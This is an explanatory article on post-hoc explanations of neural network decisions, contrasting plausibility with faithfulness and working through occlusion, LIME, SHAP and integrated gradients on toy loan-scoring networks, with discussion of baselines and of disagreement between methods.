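# Post-hoc explanation by parallel reconstruction: when the reasons given for a neural network's decision rationalise it

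## What a parallel reconstruction is and what it is compared with

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's decision produced after training, usually after the decision itself, and very often by a separate procedure. For example, a bank might use a neural network to score loan applications and refuse a loan because the score falls below its threshold. Another program then goes through the application and prints "low income, high debt" as the reasons. The applicant may well have a low income and high debt, but the printout doesn't show whether those facts lowered the score.

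### What the network computes

A neural network turns numbers into other numbers in stages. The inputs are facts about the applicant in numerical form. Between input and output sit hidden units, which are small calculations. In a common design, each one multiplies every input by a weight (a number that training has set), adds up the products and passes on the total, or zero if the total is negative. The output is a weighted sum of the hidden units. A toy network with two inputs, income and debt in tens of thousands of dollars, is small enough to write out in full:

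- surplus = income − debt, or 0 if that is negative
- strain = 2 × debt − income, or 0 if that is negative
- score = 1 + 2 × surplus − 4 × strain

The bank lends when the score is above zero. An applicant with an income of $30,000 and debts of $20,000 has a surplus of 1, a strain of 1 and a score of −1, so the bank refuses.

Even with the whole network laid out, it is awkward to state how much income counts. Another $10,000 of income would raise this applicant's score by six points, from −1 to 5. The same raise would add only two points for someone who earns $30,000 and owes nothing, from 7 to 9, because strain is already zero for a person without debts. The effect of income therefore can't be read from any single weight. The names "surplus" and "strain" also make this network easier to follow than a real one, whose hidden units come without labels.

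Working networks can have billions of weights in many layers, and a list of them would not help the applicant. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers still do not understand the system even though they know every weight exactly, can compute the output for any input and can alter any internal value. Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, attribute the difficulty to the hidden units. The last step of a typical network is a plain weighted sum, like the score above, but nobody can readily interpret the quantities that go into it.

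Someone who asks why the bank refused the loan is asking about the causal path, the chain of internal steps that led from this input to this output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes a network's weights as implementing algorithms, with different parts of the network learning different steps. For the refused applicant, the path runs through both surplus and strain. The program that printed the reasons may have used neither. It could have compared the applicant's figures with the average customer's and reported the two that stood out, or scored each input for importance and kept the top few. Either way, its output is a parallel reconstruction, an account of a decision produced by a different procedure from the one that made it.

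### Plausibility and rationalisation

People can find an account convincing even if it has nothing to do with the causal path. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, therefore distinguish plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. One of their examples resembles the bank's printout. Developers attach a text generator to a model and train the generator on explanations written by people. Its output tends to be plausible because it is trained to resemble human explanations, but nothing guarantees that it is faithful. They worry that a judge who sees such an explanation alongside a prediction of reoffending might take the explanation for the model's reasoning and act on it.

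An explanation's usefulness does not show that it is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when a model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because they would trust the model more when the highlighting looked sensible, but they would learn nothing from the highlights about what the model relied on.

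A rationalisation is a plausible account that justifies a decision without reporting what caused it. Some researchers have produced such accounts on purpose. *Rationalization* (2017) describes training a network to translate a software agent's states and actions into what a person would probably say if that person were in control. The researchers hypothesised that non-experts would find this easier to follow and would trust the agent more. By design, the text need not match the agent's real decision process, but it should give some insight into what the agent is doing.

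A parallel reconstruction is not always a rationalisation. In the toy network the printed reasons are right, in the sense that more income or less debt would have raised the score. Many networks, however, never compute a figure for each input's contribution while producing a prediction. Lobet and Chiaromonte argue that for those networks any such figure is necessarily a rationalisation, since the network contains nothing for it to match. They use the phrase "parallel rationalizations" for figures that a network produces itself but not before its prediction. Their conclusion depends on the view that an explanation has to copy something inside the network. If an explanation only has to predict correctly what would change the score, the bank's printout is not a rationalisation.

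### Behavioural and mechanistic faithfulness

Two sorting programs illustrate the difference between these standards. Both start with the list 4, 3, 1, 2. The first runs bubble sort, which goes along the list swapping neighbours that are out of order. After one pass, its list is 3, 1, 2, 4. The second runs selection sort, which begins by finding the smallest number and swapping it into first place. After one round, its list is 1, 3, 4, 2. Both programs finish with 1, 2, 3, 4, and they also produce the same result for every other list. Someone who explains selection sort by describing bubble sort will therefore predict every result correctly but be wrong about how the program got there.

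The mistaken description has behavioural faithfulness because it correctly predicts how the output changes when the inputs change. It lacks mechanistic faithfulness, which requires an explanation to describe the internal steps the system takes. An intervention, meaning a deliberate change to an input or an internal value to see how the output changes, shows the difference. If we overwrite the first number in the list with a 9 after round one, selection sort leaves the 9 at the front because it never returns to that place, whereas bubble sort keeps comparing neighbours and moves it towards the end.

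*Causal Abstraction* (2023) works through bubble sort formally, with a variable for each place in the list at each stage of the run. Merging the variables for the intermediate stages and keeping only the values they settle on leaves a rule that maps unsorted lists to sorted ones. Selection sort would leave the same rule. For neural networks, Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the mechanistic kind of faithfulness "explanatory faithfulness" and define it layer by layer. The explanation supplies an intermediate value sᵢ for each layer i, and it is faithful to the extent that these values closely match the network's actual values xᵢ over the inputs in question.

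Networks differ in the same way as the sorting programs. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied networks trained on modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. Small changes to a network's settings or starting weights led it to learn a qualitatively different algorithm from the same training data, and some networks learned several algorithms in parallel. Determining whether two networks share an algorithm is itself a research problem. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) proposes comparing the networks' internal representations, without first identifying the algorithm.

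Writers in the field use these words inconsistently. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026), a review, defines "fidelity" as how well an explanation approximates the model's predictions, while *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) defines it as agreement with the mechanisms behind the prediction. A bubble-sort account of selection sort would have perfect fidelity under the first definition and poor fidelity under the second. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that the many measures in use are mostly different specifications of the same incomplete requirement. The distinction between plausibility and faithfulness has been more stable. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) still takes it from Jacovi and Goldberg, along with their view that faithfulness comes in degrees.

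### The name, an older name, and the police

"Parallel reconstruction" is an informal name. The nearest established term is "reconstructive explanation", from the literature on expert systems, which are programs that reason from explicit rules and facts. Early expert systems such as the medical program MYCIN answered "why" and "how" questions from a trace of their execution. Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, object that a trace suits the engineers who maintain a system far better than the people who use it, and they treat explanation as a separate problem-solving task. Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, distinguishes the system's line of reasoning from the line of explanation, which a separate process constructs. Wick suggests that if the system's real strategy is too complicated for the user, the explainer could substitute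 a more understandable one.

Kühn and Birk (1993), in *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans*, built a tool that justifies plans for cutting metal parts without consulting the planner's trace at all. They also asked whether this deceives the user, and answered that developers do need the trace but the end user mainly needs to know whether the plan is good. An independent explainer can draw on knowledge that the planner had to ignore, and can even criticise the plan. This defence is reasonable for a lathe, because a sound reason to choose a cutting tool is sound whether or not the planner used it. It works badly for the loan, because the applicant may want to know whether the bank's system used something it should not have used.

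The informal name also recalls "parallel construction" in American policing. A federal agency learns about a suspect, perhaps through surveillance, and passes a tip to local police. The police find a pretext to stop the suspect's car, often a minor traffic violation, and then develop a reason to search it. If the court hears only about the traffic stop, the judge cannot examine whether the original surveillance was lawful. Human Rights Watch's *US Secret Evidence Erodes Fair Trial Rights* (2018) presents evidence of the practice from 95 criminal cases and 24 interviews. According to MuckRock's *DEA teaches agents to recreate evidence chains to hide methods*, trainers at the Drug Enforcement Administration routinely taught the technique to agents and analysts across the country.

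In both settings, true evidence can come with a false account of its origin. The drugs were in the car and the applicant's debt is high, so checking those facts does not reveal that the account is false. The two practices differ in intent. Officials who use parallel construction know where the tip came from and conceal it. Using an explanation program need not involve concealment, and the reasons it gives may happen to be the real ones. The bank's staff may well not know what caused the decision either, in which case there is no concealed record that a court could order the bank to produce.

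Intent can still come from the people who choose the program. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) focuses on cases where the giver and the receiver of an explanation have opposing interests. One example would be a bank that wants its refusals to stand and can pick whichever explanation program makes them look best.

### Norvig's proposal and Peng's objection

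Peter Norvig, then Google's research director, gave an early statement of the idea for machine learning in a talk in Sydney in June 2017. Norvig said that people decide first and generate an explanation when somebody asks, and that the explanation may not be the true one. Computerworld's *Google's research chief questions value of 'Explainable AI'* reports that Norvig then suggested developers might train one system to get an answer and then train another to explain it. Norvig said the field might end up there, but did not think explanations would be enough. Norvig also gave the example of a refused loan, where an applicant who is told that the collateral was insufficient cannot tell whether that was the reason or whether the system reacted to skin colour.

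Norvig proposed looking at many decisions together, where a bias would show. The fuller version of the report, TechCentral.ie's *Google's research chief questions value of explainable AI* (2017), adds a second check: changing an input slightly to see whether the output changes. Both checks test behaviour and require no explanation. David Ferrucci, who had run IBM's Watson project for the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, disagreed with this approach. In Axios' *The battle behind making machines more human-like* (2017), he asks for an explanation that a person can criticise before relying on the machine's answer.

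Peng (2017), in *The Machines Learn But We Don't*, replied to Norvig within three weeks. Peng argued that we settle for after-the-fact accounts from people because we have no good model of how the brain works. For a machine, Norvig's proposal implies that there is a second, more readable model that can predict the outcome. If that model is only slightly less accurate, Peng asked, why not use it instead of the original? Peng added that society has ways to hold people accountable for their decisions but no general agreement on how to do the same for machines.

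Peng's question is hard to answer for any explainer that could make the predictions alone, but many explainers could not. A text generator that is given the verdict "refused" and writes reasons for it could not have reached that verdict itself. A surrogate model, a simple model that imitates a complex one, often does so only for cases similar to a single applicant's, so it can't be relied on to predict the decision for the next applicant. These explainers cannot replace the network, but their faithfulness to it is still in doubt.

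Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) states the objection in general form. An explanation that was completely faithful to what a model computes would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. Any other explanation is inaccurate somewhere. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, a person facing one decision does not know whether that decision is in the other 10%. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds that developers then have two models to troubleshoot, and that the explanation often depends on different variables from the original because variables in real data tend to be correlated. Rudin's argument rules out an explanation that is both simpler than the model and right about everything in it, but leaves open how much a partial account can get right.

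### How post-hoc methods became dominant

Most of the field chose post-hoc explanation over models that are readable by design. Convenience was probably part of the reason, since developers can add a post-hoc method to a model they already have, while a readable design constrains them from the start. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, date the shift to 2016, when DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set up a programme on explainable AI. They say the programme brought post-hoc techniques into the mainstream, including LIME, which fits a surrogate model around a single prediction, and Grad-CAM, which marks the regions of an image that mattered to a classification. In the same year the European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation, and what Afroogh and colleagues describe as its "right to explanation" made explainability a matter of compliance.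 Inherently readable designs became secondary. Ten years later, Lobet and Chiaromonte still call feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its contribution, the dominant way to explain a network's predictions. Afroogh and colleagues would prefer that experts test and certify the outputs of AI systems instead of continuing to explain black boxes after the fact.

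## How the factors behind a decision are scored

The bank's printout listed low income and high debt as the reasons for a refusal. A program that prints such reasons usually starts with a feature attribution method, which gives each input a number called its attribution. The inputs with the largest attributions are the top factors. *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists occlusion, LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients among the most widely used of these methods. All four measure contributions against a baseline, a reference input that stands for the absence of the factors in question. Whoever runs the method has to choose the baseline.

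### Three networks with the same answer

The methods are easiest to compare on networks small enough to work through by hand. Suppose a loan application has only three yes-or-no inputs: L for low income, D for high debt and A for a recent change of address. Each is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the baseline is an applicant with none of them. The score measures risk, so the bank refuses anyone who scores above 4. The applicant being scored has all three factors.

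Two of the networks below contain a hidden unit, h = ReLU(L + D − 1), where ReLU turns a negative total into zero. With yes-or-no inputs, h is 1 for an applicant with both low income and high debt, and 0 for everyone else.

- "Both needed": score = 6h + 2A
- "Additive": score = 3L + 3D + 2A
- "Either suffices": score = 6L + 6D − 6h + 2A

In "both needed", low income and high debt add 6 points together and nothing separately. In "additive", each adds 3. In "either suffices", one of them adds 6 and the other then adds nothing more. A change of address always adds 2. There are only eight possible applicants, so a table can hold everything the networks do:

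| L, D, A | Both needed | Additive | Either suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

All three networks give our applicant 8 and the baseline applicant 0. An attribution method has to assign each factor a share of the 8.

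### Occlusion

Occlusion switches off one input at a time and records how far the output falls. If f is the network and x is the applicant, the formula is

attribution of input i = f(x) − f(x without i)

where "without i" means that input i takes its baseline value.

In "both needed", removing low income takes the score from 8 to 2, so low income gets 6. High debt also gets 6, and the address change gets 2. In "additive", low income and high debt get 3 each, and the address change gets 2. In "either suffices", low income and high debt each get 0, because the score stays at 8 when only one of them is removed. The address change then ranks first with 2 points, which is not enough for a refusal. Occlusion leaves the other 6 points unassigned because it never removes income and debt together.

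The method comes from image recognition. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether a classifier had found the object in a photograph or relied on its surroundings. They moved a grey square across the picture and recorded the probability of the correct label at each position. In a photograph of a pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the most probable label became "tennis ball".

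For text, a program masks or replaces one word at a time. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) includes this form of occlusion in a comparison across six language models, where the measured output can be the log-probability of a word the model generated. Occlusion requires no access to the network's internals. It takes one run for the original input and one for each part removed, which is four runs for the loan but can be thousands for a photograph cut into small patches.

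### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, removes several factors at once and fits a surrogate model to the results. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it. The procedure has four steps:

1. Make many variants of the input by switching off random sets of factors.
2. Run the network on every variant.
3. Give each variant a weight, which is larger the closer the variant is to the original.
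4. Fit a weighted sum of the factors to the network's outputs. Its coefficients, or slopes, are the attributions.

In symbols, LIME looks for the surrogate g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g), with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here z runs over the variants, D(x, z) is the distance between a variant and the original, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Ω is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues used it to cap the number of factors at K, a limit the user sets. Their program first selects K factors with a form of regression that drops weak ones, then fits a slope for each selected factor.

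The loan example needs no sampling, because the program can run all eight variants. Suppose first that the variants all have equal weight. The slope for low income is then the average score with it minus the average score without it, which is 4 − 1 = 3 in "both needed" and 7 − 4 = 3 in "either suffices". The slopes are 3, 3 and 2 for all three networks, but the surrogates are inaccurate for two of them. The best fit to "both needed" is −1.5 + 3L + 3D + 2A, which gives our applicant 6.5 instead of 8, and the best fit to "either suffices" gives 9.5.

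LIME, however, normally gives more weight to variants closer to the original. If D is straight-line distance, each factor removed multiplies a variant's weight by the same fraction. With a fraction of one third, the slopes become 4.5, 4.5 and 2 for "both needed", and 1.5, 1.5 and 2 for "either suffices". The address change is now the top factor in "either suffices". As the weighting narrows further, the slopes approach the occlusion scores of 6, 6, 2 and 0, 0, 2. The width of the weighting, which the applicant is never told, can therefore change which reason is listed first.

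LIME's output can still be informative on real models. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of unseen posts correctly. For one post, LIME listed words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, almost all of them in the atheism class. With 5,000 variants, explaining one prediction of a random forest of 1,000 decision trees took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction of Google's Inception image network took about ten minutes.

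Deleting words leaves broken sentences, and a network's response to a broken sentence may be poor evidence of how it responds to normal text. *LIME-LLM* (2026) describes a variant of LIME that fills the gaps with fluent text from a language model and scored higher than the original on all three of the paper's benchmarks. But keeping a sentence fluent can mean changing a whole phrase, which makes it harder to tell which word changed the network's output.

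### Shapley values and SHAP

In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a joint payoff among the players who produced it. Each player's share is the amount they add when the players join one at a time, averaged over all possible orders of joining. Applied to a prediction, the method treats the inputs as the players and the output as the payoff.

Three factors can be added in six orders, and low income comes after high debt in three of them. In "both needed", low income adds 6 in those three orders and nothing in the others, so its Shapley value, the average over all six, is 3. In "either suffices", low income adds 6 only if it comes before high debt, and the average is again 3. The Shapley values are 3, 3 and 2 for all three networks.

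The usual formula groups the orders by which inputs have already arrived:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

φᵢ is the attribution of input i, d is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of the other inputs. v(S) is the output when only the inputs in S are present, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those inputs come before i. For low income in "both needed", the sets are: nothing, debt, address, and debt with address. Their shares are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. Low income adds 0, 6, 0 and 6 points to them, and the weighted sum is 1 + 2 = 3.

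An exact calculation needs the output for all 2ᵈ sets. That is eight for the loan and more than a million for 20 inputs, and Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call it generally infeasible beyond that. Earlier researchers had already estimated Shapley values for predictions by sampling. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave the approach the name SHAP, for SHapley Additive exPlanations, and a theoretical argument. They showed that LIME and five other methods all explain a prediction with the same kind of formula, a constant plus one number for each input that is present. Among formulas of this kind, only Shapley values meet three conditions:

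- Local accuracy: the formula gives the network's actual output for the input in question.
- Missingness: an absent input gets zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that an input adds at least as much as before in every combination, its attribution does not fall.

LIME's weights, which Lundberg and Lee describe as heuristic, do not in general satisfy these conditions. For example, the surrogate that gave our applicant 6.5 instead of 8 fails local accuracy. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP keeps LIME's regression but gives a variant with k of the d factors present the weight (d − 1) / [C(d, k) × k × (d − k)], where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k factors from d. The weight is infinite for the baseline and the original input, so the fitted formula must match the model's output exactly for both. With three factors, the other six variants have equal weights. The resulting formula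 for "both needed" is 3L + 3D + 2A, which gives the applicant the correct score of 8.

Programs now use different versions of SHAP for different models. TreeSHAP exploits the structure of decision trees to compute exact values quickly. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, could not use such a shortcut for their credit-risk model, which combines five learners through a small neural network. They estimated the values from sampled orders of arrival and filled in missing inputs from 200 training examples. With 17 inputs and those 200 examples, an exact calculation would have needed about 26 million runs of the model for each applicant. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the computation also limits SHAP's use on long texts at scale.

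### Integrated gradients

A gradient measures how steeply the output rises as one input increases slightly. It takes little computation, but it can be zero for an input that made a large difference. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a one-input network, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The output rises from 0 to 1 between a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, but it stops rising at x = 1, so the gradient at 2 is zero.

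Their method, integrated gradients, moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and averages the gradient along the way. It then multiplies the average by the change in the input:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

x′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. For the loan, all three inputs rise together from 0 to 1. In "both needed", h stays at zero until the halfway point, so the gradient for low income is 0 on the first half of the line and 6 on the second. In "either suffices" it is 6 on the first half and 0 on the second. Both average 3, and the full result is once more 3, 3 and 2 for all three networks. Nobody can have a low income to the extent of 0.3, but a network will compute a score for such an applicant anyway.

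In practice, a program adds up gradients at separate points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found 20 to 300 points enough for most networks, though they used up to 1,000 for a translation system. The amount of computation does not grow with the number of inputs as it does for exact Shapley values. But the program needs the network's gradients, so someone who can only submit inputs and read scores can't run it. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, sort methods by this kind of requirement and list SHAP among those that need only the model's outputs.

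The original experiments with integrated gradients included a network that sorted questions by the type of answer they called for. The method attributed the network's predictions to sensible phrases such as "how many", but also showed that the network treated the word "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question.

Later versions of integrated gradients change the baseline or the path. Expected gradients averages the result over many baselines from the training data. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) replaces the straight line from baseline to input, which can pass through inputs unlike anything the network was trained on. Sundararajan and colleagues had argued that the straight line is the only path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn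 (2023) report counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims and give other sets of conditions that only integrated gradients satisfies.

### Completeness and linearity

The attributions for low income, high debt and address change, in that order, are:

| Method | Both needed | Additive | Either suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 6, 6, 2 | 3, 3, 2 | 0, 0, 2 |
| LIME, equal weights | 3, 3, 2 | 3, 3, 2 | 3, 3, 2 |
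| LIME, each removal cuts the weight to a third | 4.5, 4.5, 2 | 3, 3, 2 | 1.5, 1.5, 2 |
| Shapley values | 3, 3, 2 | 3, 3, 2 | 3, 3, 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 3, 3, 2 | 3, 3, 2 | 3, 3, 2 |

A method is complete if its attributions always sum to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline. If the baseline is a whole population, the average output over that population replaces the single baseline output. Shapley values and integrated gradients are complete. For our applicant the difference is 8 − 0 = 8, but occlusion's scores sum to 14 in "both needed" and to 2 in "either suffices", so occlusion is not complete.

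A method is linear if the attributions for a weighted sum of two networks are the same weighted sum of the separate attributions. "Both needed" and "either suffices" add up to 6L + 6D + 4A, which is twice "additive". In every row of the table, the attributions in the outer columns also add up to twice those in the middle. Occlusion is therefore linear without being complete. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) uses a narrower definition that concerns only models without interactions, in which each input's attribution must be the same as if its own term were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients meet that definition too.

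These properties explain why Shapley values and integrated gradients agree on the loan. Linearity lets us score the address term, 2A, separately. Both methods give zero to inputs that a function ignores, so by completeness the address gets all 2 points of that term. Both also give equal scores to inputs with identical roles, so income and debt, whose roles are identical in each network, split the remaining 6 points equally. Any method with these properties must give 3 to income, 3 to debt and 2 to the address, so the agreement is not independent evidence that these scores are right.

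Shapley values and integrated gradients can also differ. Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented integrated gradients, take the function min(x₁, x₂), which returns the smaller of its two inputs, with a baseline of zero and an input of x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, x₁ is always the smaller, so integrated gradients assigns x₁ the whole output of 1. Shapley values assign each input one half, because the output stays at zero until both inputs have changed from the baseline to their actual values. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between these results "somewhat subjective".

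### Baselines and missing values

The baseline of all zeros compares our applicant with someone who has none of the three factors. The bank could instead compare the applicant with a customer who has high debt but neither of the other factors. All four methods then give high debt zero, because both people have it. Low income gets 6 in "both needed", 3 in "additive" and 0 in "either suffices", and the address change gets 2 in each. High debt drops out of the reasons only because the baseline changed. Sarpong and Commey work through a similar case using x₁ × x₂ and conclude that both sets of scores are valid answers to different questions.

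The baseline for images has often been black. Sundararajan and colleagues recommended it because a black image contains no objects. But their formula multiplies by the difference between input and baseline, so a pixel that is already black gets a score of zero even if the network relies on that region being dark.

Many inputs have no value that means "absent". Setting a customer's income to zero, for example, doesn't remove it, because an income of zero is itself a striking fact about the customer. SHAP programs therefore often fill in missing inputs with values from other customers. A marginal calculation draws these values without regard to the known ones, while a conditional calculation draws them only from customers who match the known values. The two calculations give the same results if the inputs are independent of one another, but inputs usually aren't independent.

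The choice affects even the "additive" network, on which all the methods agreed. Suppose that half of the bank's customers have low incomes and half have high debts, with no connection between the two. Suppose also that the customers with low incomes are exactly the ones who recently moved. The average score is then 4, which leaves 4 points of our applicant's 8 to explain. The marginal calculation gives 1.5 to income, 1.5 to debt and 1 to the address. In the conditional calculation, knowing whether a customer has a low income reveals whether they recently moved, and vice versa. Income and address therefore get 1.25 each, even though the network gives the address less weight, and debt alone ranks highest with 1.5.

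Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values by the conditional calculation but approximate them by assuming independent inputs, which gives the marginal one, so a printout labelled "SHAP" could come from either calculation. Researchers still disagree over which is better. As Sarpong and Commey recount, Janzing and colleagues prefer the marginal version because the conditional one confuses association with causation. Aas and colleagues prefer the conditional version for risk management because the marginal one runs the model on combinations of inputs that never occur, such as a low-income customer of this bank who has not moved.

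Occlusion depends on similar choices. Schlegel and Hänsch (2026) tested them in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, using a network that finds floods in satellite radar images. They varied the size and shape of the removed patches and tried five ways to fill them, including the darkest value in the image, an average for dry land, patches from elsewhere and a shuffle of the original pixels. The maps of important regions changed with these settings and sometimes contradicted each other. Calm water looks dark on radar, so filling a patch with the darkest value may make the network detect more flooding.

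### How often the methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 21 had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. They mostly ignored differences in the raw numbers, which are on different scales, and worried about differences in which factors ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the outcome.

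The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients, on four data sets. One data set, COMPAS, describes criminal defendants by seven features and labels them by risk of reoffending. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. Disagreement was stronger on a credit data set with 20 features, and severe for a network that sorted news sentences by topic. For most pairs of methods applied to that network, fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words held the same rank in both lists.

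On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP shared about 95% of their top regions, probably in part because both used the same ready-made regions. Integrated gradients and a related method, SmoothGrad, scored individual pixels, and their rankings had a correlation of only 0.001.

Recent measurements suggest that methods often agree on a broad set of factors but not on the first few. Pratama and Tseng ranked the inputs of their credit-risk model by average importance. SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten inputs but only one of their top three. Owning a home ranked first under LIME but eleventh under SHAP. The SHAP averages covered 100 applicants and the LIME averages 50, so differences between the samples may explain part of the gap. *PLEX* (2025) compares LIME with a new method for language-model classifiers that detect emotions in text. The two methods ranked the same word first nearly 80% of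 the time, but their top three words overlapped by only about half.

Some comparisons find more agreement between methods. On a diabetes data set, *CID* (2025) finds that SHAP, LIME and DiCE (which is based on small changes that would reverse a prediction) tend to pick the same top four features, though CID's own method often picks others. The models were a logistic regression and a random forest, and Krishna and colleagues had found that disagreement tends to grow with model complexity.

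Explanations can differ because the scoring methods differ or because the models do. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) keeps the method fixed and compares different models that made the same prediction. In 76.8% of 93,510 comparisons, at least one of the top three SHAP features differed. Both explanations may be correct, since two models can reach the same prediction in different ways. When two methods disagree about one model, the disagreement comes from the scoring alone, because the model's internal steps are the same.

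*GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement between methods to how they mask inputs and how they divide up the effects of interactions between inputs. Both causes appear in the loan example. The "additive" network has no interactions, and its scores changed only with the baseline or the way of filling in missing values. The other two networks have an interaction between income and debt, which occlusion counts twice in "both needed" and not at all in "either suffices".

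Practitioners have no agreed way to choose between conflicting scores. In 86% of the responses to an online study by Krishna and colleagues, people either used arbitrary rules, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know what to do. Removal tests, which delete highly ranked inputs and measure the effect, can help to compare methods, but the tester must again decide what replaces the deleted inputs. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites a theoretical result that no single method can approximate every model faithfully everywhere.

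Sarpong and Commey argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two conflicting methods is correct, because the methods rest on different assumptions. They propose that anyone who publishes attributions should also publish the baseline, the treatment of missing inputs and the other choices behind them. This would matter a good deal for the loan, because the method changes the reasons the applicant is given. If the bank uses "either suffices" and explains it with occlusion, the applicant is told that the main reason was a change of address. With SHAP and the same baseline, the main reasons are low income and high debt.

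## From scores to a short list of stated reasons

A refused applicant usually gets a few short reasons rather than a table of attributions. To produce them, a program ranks the factors and keeps the top few. It may also merge related factors or drop ones that would make no sense to the applicant. The program or a second model then puts the remaining factors into words. Every step discards information, so the stated reasons can mislead even if all the attributions are right.

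### Ranking and cutting

Suppose a network adds up the contributions of a hundred factors and the bank refuses anyone who scores above 4. For one applicant, four factors contribute 0.3 each and the other ninety-six contribute 0.05 each, so the score is 4 × 0.3 + 96 × 0.05 = 6.0. The four largest factors belong at the top of the list, since each counts six times as much as any of the others, but together they supply only 1.2 of the 6 points. Without them, the score would be 4.8 and the bank would still refuse. To get down to 4, the applicant would also have to get rid of sixteen of the smaller factors.

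The four listed reasons are true, but the list leaves out how much of the score they account for. The bank could add that they make up 20% of the score, though the applicant would still not know what made up the other 80%.

Attributions on real data can be less spread out. In the credit-risk model that Pratama and Tseng built, the top four inputs carried 72.3% of an applicant's total attribution on average, counting positive and negative attributions alike. For the median applicant, reaching 80% took six of the 17 inputs. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested whether an explanation of one answer helps a second language model predict how a question-answering model will answer a different question about the same passage. Quoting the most influential sentence of the passage raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 13.8 percentage points on average,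 and quoting the top three raised it by 16.9, so most of the benefit came from the first sentence.

Ranking can also lose the direction of a factor. Many programs rank by absolute size, so a factor that helped the applicant can come first in a list of reasons for refusal. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, found an extreme case in data on Portuguese school students. They imagined a school that assigns remedial classes to anyone whose predicted risk of failing exceeds 10%. For a third of the students they sampled above that threshold, all three top SHAP factors had lowered the predicted risk, so none was a reason for the decision. A program can avoid this by listing only unfavourable factors, but the list then omits whatever counted in the person's favour.

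### Yampolskiy's argument

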